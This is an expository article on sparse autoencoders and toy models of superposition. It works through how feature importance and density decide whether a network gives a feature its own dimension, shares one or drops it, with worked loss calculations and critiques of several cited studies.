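# Feature importance and sparsity penalties in sparse autoencoders

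## What do importance, sparsity and superposition mean for a sparse autoencoder?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of many parts, with only a few active at any moment, in the hope that a person can name each part. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network arrives at its output. Every sparse autoencoder needs some pressure to keep most parts inactive, and the people training it must choose how strong that pressure is. They usually apply the same rule to every part, even though the parts differ widely in frequency and importance. How often a part appears ranges from half of all text to once in a million words, and its effect on the model's next word ranges from decisive to almost none.

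### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model used in much of this research, the vector that passes from layer to layer (the residual stream) has 768 numbers, so each token is represented as a point in 768-dimensional space.

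Work on sparse autoencoders assumes that this vector is a sum of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", and each feature has its own direction in the space. When the property is present, the vector contains a multiple of that direction, larger the more strongly the feature is active. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write the assumption as

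x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where x is the activation vector, b a constant offset, dᵢ the direction of feature i (an arrow of length one) and fᵢ the feature's activation on this input. The assumption does not hold everywhere. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, describe evidence that some models lay out the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, though they add that the reading is contested.

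A network would be easiest to interpret if each neuron represented one feature. A neuron is a single coordinate of a layer in which the network applies its nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. Real neurons often respond to more than one feature, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In the small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

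One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, developed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which says that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Overlap causes interference, a false signal that one feature produces when another is read out.

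The smallest example of superposition, which Shi and colleagues work through, stores two features in one dimension, the first as a positive number and the second as a negative one. The sign correctly identifies the active feature as long as at most one is active. If both are active at equal strength, they cancel and neither can be detected. If each feature is active independently on a share p of inputs (its density), both are active on a share p², which is one input in four when p is a half and one in ten thousand when p is a hundredth. Rare features can therefore share a dimension with little interference, and how far a trained network does this also depends on how much each feature matters.

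*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), stresses that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it. If two features are at right angles to each other but rotated 45 degrees from the neurons' axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the features do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons. They explain this result using an example with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours a neuron that responds to two features.

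### The autoencoder and its loss

If features do outnumber dimensions, a method that returns at most one direction per dimension, as principal component analysis does, cannot list them all. A sparse autoencoder has many more directions than that. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set out the standard version, which in slightly simplified notation is

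z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies the activation vector by a matrix E and adds an offset c, then ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The entries of z are the latents. The second line is the decoder. Each column of the matrix D is one latent's direction, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of those directions, weighted by the entries of z. Bricken and colleagues focused on an autoencoder with 4,096 latents for a layer of 512 neurons and went up to 131,072 latents. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

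A latent is a unit of the autoencoder, while a feature belongs to the network under study. Researchers hope that latents and features match one to one, but the equations don't guarantee it.

The loss has two competing terms. The squared reconstruction error falls as more latents become active, while the sparsity penalty, here an L1 penalty, adds λ times each latent's activation. Ideally, the penalty would be on L0, the number of latents active on an input. But a small change to the weights almost never changes that number, so gradient descent, the usual training procedure, can't be used to reduce it directly. Gradient descent can reduce L1, but the L1 penalty also pushes activations below their true size, an effect called shrinkage. Trainers also hold the columns of D at length one. Otherwise, the autoencoder could lower the penalty without turning off any latents, by making every activation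 tiny and lengthening the columns to compensate.

Later designs differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents. TopK, from Gao and colleagues, drops the penalty and sets the number directly. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies that limit to a whole batch instead of each input, so a complicated input can have more active latents than a simple one. Gated autoencoders compute whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it activates. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) introduces JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold and penalizes L0 itself, using an approximate gradient to make this count trainable.

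| Design | Which latents are active | What the researcher sets |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | Any with a positive encoder output | λ, the price per unit of activation |
| TopK | The k largest on each input | k |
| BatchTopK | The largest across a batch, k per input on average | The average k |
| Gated | Those that a separate gate switches on | λ, charged on the gate's signal |
| JumpReLU | Those above a learned threshold, one per latent | λ, the price per active latent |

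In each design the researcher sets one number, and it applies to all latents alike.

### Two meanings of sparsity

"Sparsity" can refer to the data or to the autoencoder. A feature's sparsity is the share of inputs on which it is absent, S = 1 − p. Elhage and colleagues guess that language models have features for people as little known as some of the paper's authors, whose names presumably make up less than one token in a million. A feature's sparsity depends on the text and the network, so changing the autoencoder's settings does not affect it.

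An autoencoder's sparsity is how few latents it uses at once. Researchers control it through λ or k and usually measure it by the average L0, the mean number of latents active on a token. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained a standard autoencoder with 46,080 latents on GPT-2 small. With λ = 4, about 26,000 of the latents were active at least once in 500,000 tokens of training data, and the average L0 was 69.4.

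The average L0 is the sum of the densities of all the latents, which links the two kinds of sparsity. In that autoencoder, the average density of a working latent was 69.4 divided by 26,000, or about 0.27% of tokens. This average gives little information about how density varies between latents. One latent active on every token adds as much to L0 as a thousand latents each active on one token in a thousand. Raising λ lowers the average L0, but the new total does not show which latents became less active.

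### Three meanings of importance

In the toy models, importance is a number that the researcher sets in the loss. Elhage and colleagues train a small network to compress a list of feature values x₁, x₂, … into fewer dimensions and then recover them as x′₁, x′₂, … . The loss is the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all features, where the weight Iᵢ is the importance assigned to feature i. In one experiment with twenty features, each weight is 0.7 times the one before, so an error on the last feature adds about a thousandth as much to the loss as the same error on the first. The weight stands in for how useful the feature is. Their example of a useful feature is a floppy-ear detector in an image classifier that has to tell dog breeds apart. In the toy model the weight measures usefulness exactly, because recovering the features is the network's whole task, but a language model has no such list of weights.

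A sparse autoencoder's loss does contain an implicit ranking. Suppose the autoencoder drops feature i entirely, and suppose the feature's direction overlaps with no other. Wherever the feature is active, the squared error rises by fᵢ²; elsewhere nothing changes. The average rise is the feature's density multiplied by its mean squared activation when active. This is its reconstruction share. (For a very common feature the true figure is somewhat lower, since the offset b can make up for the constant part. Shi and colleagues put it precisely: squared error weights a direction by its variance.)

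Causal importance is how much the model's output changes when someone removes or alters the feature. One measure is the increase in the model's prediction loss. This loss is higher when the model gives less probability to the token that actually comes next. Another measure is the KL divergence, which measures how far the new next-token probabilities are from the old ones. With either measure, one has to say whether it is averaged over all text or only over the places where the feature is active, because the two averages differ greatly for rare features.

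Two imaginary features show how much the meanings can differ. The first is active in code that uses Django, a website framework, just before the token "django". Without this feature, the model's probability for that token drops from 0.9 to 0.009, which adds ln 100, or about 4.6, to the loss on that token. The second is active throughout the second half of every passage, but later layers hardly use it.

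| | Django feature | Second-half feature |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Activation when active | 10 | 4 |
| Reconstruction share | 0.01 | 8 |
| Rise in loss on removal, per active token | 4.6 | 0.0002 |
| Rise in loss on removal, averaged over all tokens | 0.00046 | 0.0001 |

The second feature's reconstruction share is 800 times the Django feature's, or 400 times if the offset absorbs what it can. The Django feature has greater causal importance, 23,000 times the second feature's where the features are active but less than 5 times over all text.

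Braun and colleagues found something like the second feature when they studied GPT-2 small. In the activations before layer 10, the direction of greatest variance has almost no effect on the output. When they replaced each token's component along that direction with the component from another text, the output changed by a KL divergence of only 0.01, the smallest change among the thirty directions with the most variance. Their standard autoencoder nonetheless reproduced the direction accurately, and it had a cluster of 593 latents that pointed partly away from that direction. A second autoencoder, trained to preserve the model's output and later activations, had 2 latents in the same region.

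This case is less clear-cut than the imaginary one. Activations along this direction are huge at the first token of a text. The team left that token out of the replacement, and the second autoencoder kept the direction there too. A direction of greatest variance may also mix several features. Still, at all other positions, the standard autoencoder tracked a quantity that the model barely used.

### What the loss leaves out

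Both terms of the standard loss depend only on the activation vector and the latents. The loss therefore reflects how often and how strongly a feature is active, but not how it affects the model's output. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge this and see it as an advantage, because the downstream effects that training ignores can serve as an independent check on the latents it finds.

Braun and colleagues consider the omission a flaw, because an autoencoder may use its limited latents on unimportant features. They concede that this would do no harm if a network had a small, fixed set of features, because the autoencoder would find them all. But larger autoencoders tend to split a feature into narrower ones that each cover less of the data, and in the limit every data point could have its own latent. If so, there are always more features than latents, and a feature's frequency and strength determine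 whether it gets one. Whether the sparsity penalty should keep treating all latents alike then depends on how causal importance is distributed across features of different frequency and strength.

Nobody knew that distribution in 2022, when Elhage and colleagues listed as an open question whether anyone could estimate the importance curve or the sparsity curve of a real model, meaning how quickly each quantity falls from the top feature to the bottom one. They wrote that, if the toy models are any guide, these curves are "the most important properties for understanding the problem". They suggested training models of various sizes, or with various amounts of regularization (pressure towards simpler solutions), and working backwards to the curves from the losses and from how sparsely the neurons fire. Four years later, Shi and colleagues still listed as open a related question, whether superposition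 fades as networks get wider, because no one has derived a general condition on the two curves that would decide it. The toy experiments mostly gave every feature the same sparsity and varied only the assigned importance.

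## When does a toy model give a feature its own dimension?

In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, the researcher makes up the features, so there is no doubt about what the network ought to store. Each input is a list of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, independent of the others. The network compresses these n values into m numbers and restores them in two steps:

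h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is feature i's direction in the m-dimensional space. The decoder uses the transpose of W, so it reads each feature along that same direction. Training adjusts W and the offsets b to reduce the importance-weighted squared error.

The length of Wᵢ is close to one if the network represents feature i and close to zero if it does not. The feature's overlap with the others is the sum of (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)² over every other feature j, where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length one. Together, these two measurements show whether a feature is dropped (length near zero), shared (length near one, with overlap) or dedicated (length near one, without overlap).

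### Why a linear model never shares

Without the ReLU, the loss is, up to a constant factor,

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second is interference, which grows as their directions overlap. With two features and one dimension, representing only the first, W = [1, 0], leaves a loss of I₂. Adding the second at full length, W = [1, −1], removes that loss but creates interference of I₁ + I₂, which is always more. W = [1, 1] gives the same result because the interference term is squared, and intermediate lengths do no better. Elhage and colleagues note that, in general, a linear model never achieves a lower loss by representing more features than it has dimensions. It keeps the m most important features, as principal component analysis would. Sparsity doesn't change this because it scales both sums equally.

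The ReLU breaks this symmetry between positive and negative interference. If feature 1 is active alone and feature 2 points in the opposite direction, the readout of feature 2 is negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero, which is correct. Interference then does harm only when it is positive or when several features are active together. The share of inputs with k active features is proportional to (1 − S)ᵏSⁿ⁻ᵏ, so as S approaches one, almost every input has at most one active feature. The network can also remove small positive interference by making the offset b slightly negative. This weakens the true signal too, and the trained networks compensate with longer feature vectors.

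Shi and colleagues consider three features at 120 degrees to each other in a plane. When one is active alone, the other two readouts are minus half its value, and the ReLU sets these to zero, so recovery is exact. When all three are equally active, their directions sum to zero, so h is the same as when no feature is active, and no decoder could tell the two inputs apart.

### Twenty features in five dimensions

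The twenty-feature experiment, with importances Iᵢ = 0.7ⁱ, used m = 5 dimensions. With dense inputs (S = 0), the ReLU network, like the linear one, gives each of the five most important features its own dimension and doesn't represent the other fifteen. For each of those fifteen, it sets the offset to the feature's average value, which is the best constant guess.

As Elhage and colleagues made the inputs sparser, the network represented more features, and the least important ones were the first to share dimensions. These formed antipodal pairs, in which two features point in exactly opposite directions, while the most important features kept their own dimensions. At high sparsity, every feature shared a dimension, including the most important one. A larger network with 80 features in 20 dimensions, where each feature was 0.9 times as important as the one before, showed a similar pattern.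 *Toy Model of Superposition*, an interactive web page, lets readers retrain the twenty-feature network at seven densities between 1 and 0.001.

The stages are easier to see in a still smaller run, with five features in two dimensions. At S = 0, the two most important features had their own perpendicular directions. At S = 0.8, the four most important formed two opposite pairs and the fifth was absent. At S = 0.9, all five formed a pentagon. Going from four features to five is a large step because at most 2m directions in m dimensions can avoid positive overlap altogether, and opposite pairs achieve that maximum. Any further feature has to interfere positively with another, and the ReLU alone no longer removes the error.

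In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained the same kind of network on 32 features in 8 dimensions, with S = 0.95 and importance again falling by a factor of 0.9. The network represented the 22 most important features and dropped the other ten. Training produced this sharp cut-off even though the set-up doesn't specify one, and the network represented well over the sixteen features that could avoid positive overlap.

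### Two features competing for one dimension

Elhage and colleagues reduced the problem to two features and one dimension, because with twenty features it is hard to tell why any one of them ended up where it did. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varied the density of both together from 1 down to 0.01. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The resulting map, which they call a phase diagram, has three regions: the second feature is dropped, it shares the dimension with the first, or it has the dimension to itself and the first is dropped.

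A short calculation comparing three candidate solutions reproduces the main boundaries. It assumes that both features have density p = 1 − S and leaves out the offset b.

If W = [1, 0], the network reconstructs feature 1 perfectly and always outputs zero for feature 2. The squared error is then x₂² whenever feature 2 is active. The average of x² is 1/3 when x is uniform between 0 and 1, so the expected loss is I₂p/3. By the same reasoning, the expected loss for W = [0, 1] is I₁p/3.

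If W = [1, −1], then h = x₁ − x₂. The output is wrong only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². In that case, the model reconstructs the larger value as the difference between the two and the smaller value as zero. Both errors equal the smaller value, whose average square is 1/6, so the expected loss is (I₁ + I₂)p²/6.

If feature 2 is no more important than feature 1, the real choice is between dropping feature 2 and sharing. Sharing is cheaper when

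(I₁ + I₂)p²/6 < I₂p/3, that is, when p < 2I₂/(I₁ + I₂)

| Importance of feature 2 (feature 1 = 1) | Sharing beats dropping below a density of |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 |

For importances of 1 and 0.1, dropping feature 2 gives a lower loss than sharing the dimension at a density p of 0.5 (0.017 against 0.046), but a higher loss at a density of 0.05 (0.0017 against 0.0005). The loss from dropping is proportional to p and the loss from sharing to p², so for any two importances above zero, sharing gives the lower loss once the density is low enough. Importance alone therefore never guarantees a feature its own dimension here. Feature 1 has the dimension to itself only as long as the loss that sharing would add, most of it on feature 1, exceeds the loss that representing feature 2 would remove.

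With three features and two dimensions, one feature can have its own dimension while the other two share the second. Representing two features in opposite directions adds p²/6 times the sum of their importances to the loss. Among these pairings, the loss is therefore lowest when the two least important features share a dimension and the most important one has its own. Elhage and colleagues compared four candidates for this case: dropping the extra feature, dropping one of the others, pairing the extra feature with one of the others, and pairing the other two. They left out the arrangement in which all three features share the two dimensions.

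The change from one region to another is abrupt in these calculations. Each candidate solution has its own loss curve, and where two curves cross, the best solution jumps from one set of weights to a quite different one. Physicists call this a first-order phase transition.

The exact position of the boundary depends on details unrelated to importance. If active features always have the value 1, as in a version by Shi and colleagues, the network loses both values when the two features are active together, and for equal importances sharing a dimension is better only below p = 1/2. Allowing an offset also makes dropping a feature more favorable, because the network can then output the missing feature's average, p/2, instead of zero. This reduces the loss from dropping the feature to I₂(p/3 − p²/4) and moves the boundary for importances of 1 and 0.1 from p = 0.18 to p = 0.16, if the opposite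 pair is unchanged.

The two-feature rule also does not hold in a network with many more features than dimensions. At the density of 0.05 in Bal's run, the rule predicts that a feature will share a dimension with the most important feature if it is at least 2.6% as important. The least important of the 32 features was almost 4% as important, but training still dropped it and nine others. The rule assumes that a partner is available in the exactly opposite direction, and 8 dimensions do not have enough such directions for 32 features.

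### An exact solution and the "confused feature"

Comparing a few candidate sets of weights can miss the best one, as it does for dense features. Tom McGrath, a research scientist at DeepMind, solved the case of two features and one dimension exactly, without the offset, in a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper. He split the average over inputs according to which features are zero, and replaced the ReLU by integrating only over the region where its argument is positive. This gives the loss for every W, so one can look for the minimum directly.

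Many of the lowest points resembled the three candidates, with somewhat different weights. McGrath also found a solution that the original calculation had left out, with W₁ and W₂ both near 1/√2. Both features then point the same way, h depends only on their sum, and the decoder outputs about half the sum for each. He called this the "confused feature" regime. It occurs when sparsity is low and both features are important.

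When both importances are 1, the same arithmetic gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4 for the confused solution and p²/3 for the opposite pair, so the confused solution has the lower loss once p exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57. At p = 1 the losses are 0.083 and 0.333. The table's entry that sharing gives the lower loss at any density below 1 is therefore true only when sharing is compared with dropping a feature. Features that are active more than half the time can end up merged, so that neither is dropped but they can't be read separately.

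McGrath's solution also shows that the transition is not entirely abrupt. In part of it, the best weights shift gradually from one arrangement towards another as sparsity changes, which explains a blurred area in the trained phase diagram where the three regions meet. The transition between the opposite pair and the confused solution appears to be a jump. In some settings the loss has two low points, and near a transition the better one can be much harder for gradient descent to reach, so a trained network may end up in the wrong region. Elhage and colleagues replied that they had not realised the confused solution was possible without correlated features.

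### Fractions of a dimension

"Shared" covers everything from one partner to dozens. To measure how much room a feature has, Elhage and colleagues define its dimensionality as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. The numerator measures how fully the network represents the feature, and the denominator how many features lie along its direction. For a feature with unit length and no overlap, Dᵢ = 1/1 = 1. In an opposite pair of unit length, each feature projects fully onto the other, so Dᵢ = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a triangle each of the two other features has an overlap of −1/2, so Dᵢ = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. A dropped feature scores 0. Shi and colleagues point out that the sum of Dᵢ over all features can never exceed m, which is why it makes sense to read it as a share of the available space.

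The team then trained networks with n = 400 features, all of equal importance and density, in m = 30 dimensions. As sparsity rose, the average number of dimensions per represented feature stayed near 1 for a while, then near 1/2 over a wide range of sparsities. The values of Dᵢ for individual features clustered at a handful of fractions, each corresponding to a regular shape.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions they occupy | Dᵢ |
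|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

These shapes resemble solutions of the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons that repel each other settle on a sphere. The toy network similarly has to spread its feature directions so that they interfere as little as possible. In 30 dimensions, the networks divided the space into small perpendicular blocks, each with its own pair, triangle or pentagon, so that a feature interferes only with the few others in its block. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this arrangement helps keep the loss low, because many features interfering at once would raise it.

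Two later papers support some of this with results about the mathematics of the toy model. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) studies networks with two hidden dimensions and finds that arrangements based on regular polygons dominate at high sparsity. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) proves that once the features use up all the available capacity, they must form tight frames, which are evenly spread sets of directions, and it uses this result to classify the known shapes.

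Bal reports that with dense inputs, all 160 features in a 20-dimensional network were dedicated, which is impossible if the dimensionalities Dᵢ sum to at most 20. Bal's printed formula for Dᵢ uses Wᵢ where the 2022 definition uses the unit vector Ŵᵢ, so a feature with almost no length can still score 1. Bal describes this as a blind spot of the measure, but under the 2022 definition such a feature scores close to 0.

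Another of Bal's results fits the theory well after the same correction. At S = 0.99, all 160 features had substantial length (an average ‖Wᵢ‖² of 1.40). Their reported dimensionality was 0.08, which becomes about 0.11 with the unit vector restored, close to the 0.125 each feature would get from an equal split of 20 dimensions. Every feature overlapped slightly with very many others, and the features no longer formed neat shapes.

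The same replication shows that too little training can make features appear to share dimensions. With 20 features and 20 dimensions, every feature should have its own dimension, but after 1,500 training steps about 82% of the features at S = 0.99 appeared to share one. After 8,000 steps, none did. Rare features appear in few training batches, so the network learns them slowly.

### What the authors expected to carry over

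Elhage and colleagues thought it likely that superposition would also occur in real networks, along with a mix of single-feature and polysemantic neurons. They were much less sure that real networks would show the same geometry, or that features would jump suddenly from one fraction of a dimension to another during training. They wrote that the shapes seemed "too elegant to be true" and were probably at least partly a quirk of this model.

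Several outside groups reproduced the toy model's basic results, so a coding error is unlikely. There were still reasons for doubt within the toy setting. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation and one of those groups, found that the phase diagrams look quite different with other activation functions. Shi and colleagues describe a variant with a quadratic objective in place of the ReLU, which tends to form one large block of overlapping features where the ReLU model forms small shapes. The variant handles importance more like the ReLU model does, in that the most important features get dedicated dimensions, the least important get none, and a group in between shares.

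In the quadratic model, that middle group, the features that get part of a dimension, exists only if the features' values are uneven enough. The average fourth power of a feature's value, divided by the square of its average square, must exceed 3, which is the ratio for a normal distribution. For a feature that is nonzero with probability p, and spread evenly between −1 and 1 when it is nonzero, the ratio is 1.8/p, so the condition holds when p is below 0.6. Otherwise, each feature gets a whole dimension or none. Sparsity therefore favours sharing dimensions in both models, but how features share them depends on the model.

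The regular shapes also depend on features being independent. When features tended to occur together, the networks gave them perpendicular directions where possible. In one run with two sets of ten features in ten dimensions, where each set was active or inactive as a whole, the features within each set were perpendicular and overlapped only with features in the other set. When there was no room for that, features that occur together lay side by side. With even less room, they merged, and the network represented only their sum. Features that never occur together ended up in opposite directions. Which other features a feature occurs with can therefore matter as much as its importance, and this effect is easier to imagine in a language model than a regular shape such as a square antiprism.

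In the basic model, a feature's dedicated dimension need not line up with a neuron, since rotating the whole hidden space leaves the output unchanged. Elhage and colleagues also trained a version in which the hidden layer has its own ReLU and the task is to compute the absolute value of each input. With 100 features, 40 neurons and steeply falling importance, the neurons that handled the most important features tended to handle nothing else, while the remaining neurons handled mixtures of features. Adding an L1 penalty on the hidden activations could remove superposition from their toy models, though it raised the loss. They interpret the penalty as eliminating features below some threshold of importance.

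### How much a network gains by sharing

Small networks show what happens to individual features, but not what happens when there are thousands of them. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the 2022 model with 10,000 features of equal importance and density, about 50 of them active on each input. At small widths the features split into two groups, one with directions of substantial length and the other with directions of almost zero length, though nothing distinguished the features before training. A toy model can therefore drop a feature that is as important as those it keeps, because it has no room for it.

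As the width m grew, more features were represented, until at a critical width every feature had a direction. Guo and colleagues explain the critical width with the same comparison as in the two-feature case. Leaving a feature out adds a loss proportional to p, whatever the width. Representing it adds a loss proportional to p²(n/m) log(1/p), due to noise from the other features active at the same time. The two losses are similar when m is around E log(n/E), where E is the average number of active features. For 10,000 features with 50 active on average, this gives a critical width of about 265, up to a constant factor. Beyond the critical width, the loss falls roughly as 1/m.

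The network represented more features than it had dimensions at every width, so features always shared dimensions. The transition is also continuous here, unlike the jumps in the two-feature model. With thousands of identical features, the network can start representing them a few at a time.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, prove bounds on how much sharing can achieve. To make the problem tractable, they drop the offset, let feature values be positive or negative with equal probability, and replace the ReLU with an odd power, x′ = (WᵀWx)^q applied to each entry, where q = 3 is the simplest nonlinear case. Unlike the ReLU, the power shrinks small readings of either sign. With q = 3, an interference of 0.2 becomes 0.008, while a true signal of 1 stays at 1.

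They measure the gain, meaning how far the loss falls below that of a network that always outputs zero. If no directions overlap, the best possible gain is of order pm, since each of the m dimensions serves one feature that is active a share p of the time. A linear network can do no better even with overlap. For the nonlinear network, when n exceeds m^q and m is large, the best gain lies between

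min(p·m^q, m·p^(1/q)) and min(p·m^q, m)

up to constants that depend on q and on how the feature values are distributed. The upper limit of order m requires a further condition on that distribution, which a bell curve satisfies.

The m^q term is the number of products the decoder can form from the hidden numbers. For q = 3, cubing a weighted sum of m hidden numbers gives a weighted sum of products of three of them, and there are m³ such products. The decoder is linear in these m³ products, so it can gain no more than a linear network of that width. For p below 1/m^q the two bounds agree, and the gain is of order p·m^q. With q = 3 and m = 10, ignoring constants, features rarer than one in a thousand allow a gain a hundred times larger than dedicated dimensions would. At p = 1 both bounds are of order m, the same as without overlap, so letting dense features share dimensions improves the gain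 by a constant factor at most.

The bounds leave a gap between those extremes, and closing it is the first open problem that Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner list. Their numerical tests, with 6,000 features in 10 and 15 dimensions, matched the theory for very sparse inputs and were ambiguous for denser ones. The lower bound relies on a set of m^q nearly perpendicular directions constructed using finite field theory, and they doubt that gradient descent finds anything so structured. The theorem covers only features of equal importance and equal density. They expect the method to extend to unequal importances, but have not done this.

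## What if the most important features are also the most common, or the rarest?

The experiments so far varied importance but gave every feature in a network the same density. In text, importance and density can vary separately. For example, the imaginary Django feature was rare but decisive, while the second-half feature was common but nearly useless.

### Two features with different densities

Take two features and one dimension again, without offsets. Feature 1 is the more important and is active on a share p₁ of inputs. Feature 2 is active on a share p₂, independently of feature 1. The expected losses are now

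drop feature 2: I₂p₂/3

drop feature 1: I₁p₁/3

share the dimension: (I₁ + I₂)p₁p₂/6

Sharing gives a lower loss than dropping feature 2 when

p₁ < 2I₂/(I₁ + I₂)

The density of feature 2, p₂, cancels out because both arrangements reconstruct the input perfectly when feature 2 is inactive. When it is active, dropping it always loses its value, while sharing causes an error only if feature 1 is active too, which happens a fraction p₁ of the time. So p₂ determines how many inputs the choice affects, but not which arrangement is better.

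With importances of 1 and 0.25, the threshold is 0.4, so the important feature has the dimension to itself only if it is active on more than 40% of inputs. Doubling the importance of feature 2 raises the threshold to 0.67, but doubling its density does not change the threshold.

Dropping feature 1 is never the best of these three arrangements. It would beat sharing only if p₂ exceeded 2I₁/(I₁ + I₂), which is at least 1 when feature 1 is the more important. The network therefore represents the more important feature however rare it is, but if that feature is rare, sharing is the best arrangement.

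| Expected loss (importances 1 and 0.25) | Important feature common: p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.05 | Important feature rare: p₁ = 0.05, p₂ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the less important feature | 0.0042 | 0.0417 |
| Drop the more important feature | 0.1667 | 0.0167 |
| Share | 0.0052 | 0.0052 |
| Best arrangement | The important feature alone | Share |

Increasing a feature's density, or how often it is active, increases both the loss from leaving it out and how often it interferes with other features that share its dimension. Increasing its importance makes errors on the feature add more to the loss, but doesn't make interference more frequent.

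Summaries of the subject often treat a feature's frequency and its importance as equivalent. For example, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) uses frequency as the measure of importance, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) groups dense and important features together as the ones that get cleaner directions. This is right for a feature that is both dense and important, but the calculation gives a rare, important feature a shared dimension.

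### Stretching a pentagon

When there are more features than opposite pairs can hold, a feature's own density matters again. Elhage and colleagues started with a regular pentagon, formed by five equally important features in two dimensions, each active on 5% of inputs. They then changed the density of one feature and kept the other four at 5%.

When they made that feature denser, the other four moved away from it. When they made it sparser, the other four moved closer. Below a certain density, the pentagon collapsed. The sparse feature's vector shrank to zero, and the other four formed two pairs of opposite vectors. The team confirmed that the loss curves of the two arrangements cross at this point, so this transition is abrupt too.

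In the two-feature calculation, a rarer feature 2 was no more likely to be dropped. The geometry explains the difference. Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is active alone, the readout of each neighbour rises to about 0.31 of its value, before the offset removes some of this. Four features arranged as two opposite pairs have no such error. Keeping the fifth feature makes the other four interfere with each other even on inputs where the fifth is absent. The benefit of keeping it is proportional to its density, but this added interference isn't, so keeping a rare enough feature raises the loss overall. In a crowded network, a feature can lose its direction by being too unimportant, like the ten that Bal's network dropped, or by being too rare.

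Gradient descent often gets stuck when a model has two hidden dimensions, so the team fitted each model several times and kept the solution with the lowest loss.

### Four ways to combine density and importance

Jain (2024), in *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, varied all the densities at once. Jain used the same network, with five features in two dimensions, and trained it from eight random starting points for each of four combinations of density and importance. Density rose with importance in one combination, fell with importance in another (so the most important feature was the rarest), and was assigned at random in a third. In the fourth, density varied while importance stayed equal. Jain also used a larger network, with 80 features in 20 dimensions, to estimate roughly how many features were represented.

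| Densities | What happened to five features in two dimensions | Reported norm of W, 80 features in 20 dimensions | Norm squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest for the most important | Important features dedicated, others shared; fewest represented | 4.98 | 25 |
| Lowest for the most important | Every represented feature shared | 6.60 | 44 |
| Random | Some dedicated, some shared | 5.75 | 33 |
| Varied, with equal importance | Densest features dropped, nearly all others shared | 6.43 | 41 |
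| Equal (for comparison) | | 7.55 | 57 |

The two-feature rule explains most of the middle column. A feature that is both important and common exceeds the threshold and gets its own dimension. If the most important features are the rarest, they fall below the threshold and share dimensions. With equal importances the threshold is 1, so no feature exceeds it. A feature therefore needs to be both important and common to get its own dimension. Jain concluded that importance matters more than density because no feature got its own dimension when importance was equal, but the same was true when importance varied and the important features were rare.

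Jain's networks represented at most four of the five features, and often only three, whereas five equally dense features can form a pentagon. Four features fit in two opposite pairs, and the stretched pentagon also changed into this arrangement once one of its features was rare enough.

The norm in the table is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries of W. Jain uses it as a proxy for the number of features represented, but it is the square of the norm that approximates this number, because each represented feature adds about 1 to the sum of squares. The reported values look unsquared, since 7.55 would otherwise mean that a network with 20 dimensions represents fewer than eight features, which it has no reason to do. Squaring the values gives between 25 and 57 of the 80 features, without changing the order of the cases. Even these are probably overestimates, because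 features that share dimensions tend to have vectors longer than 1. At the average squared length of 1.40 that Bal found in a very sparse network, 57 would mean about 41 features.

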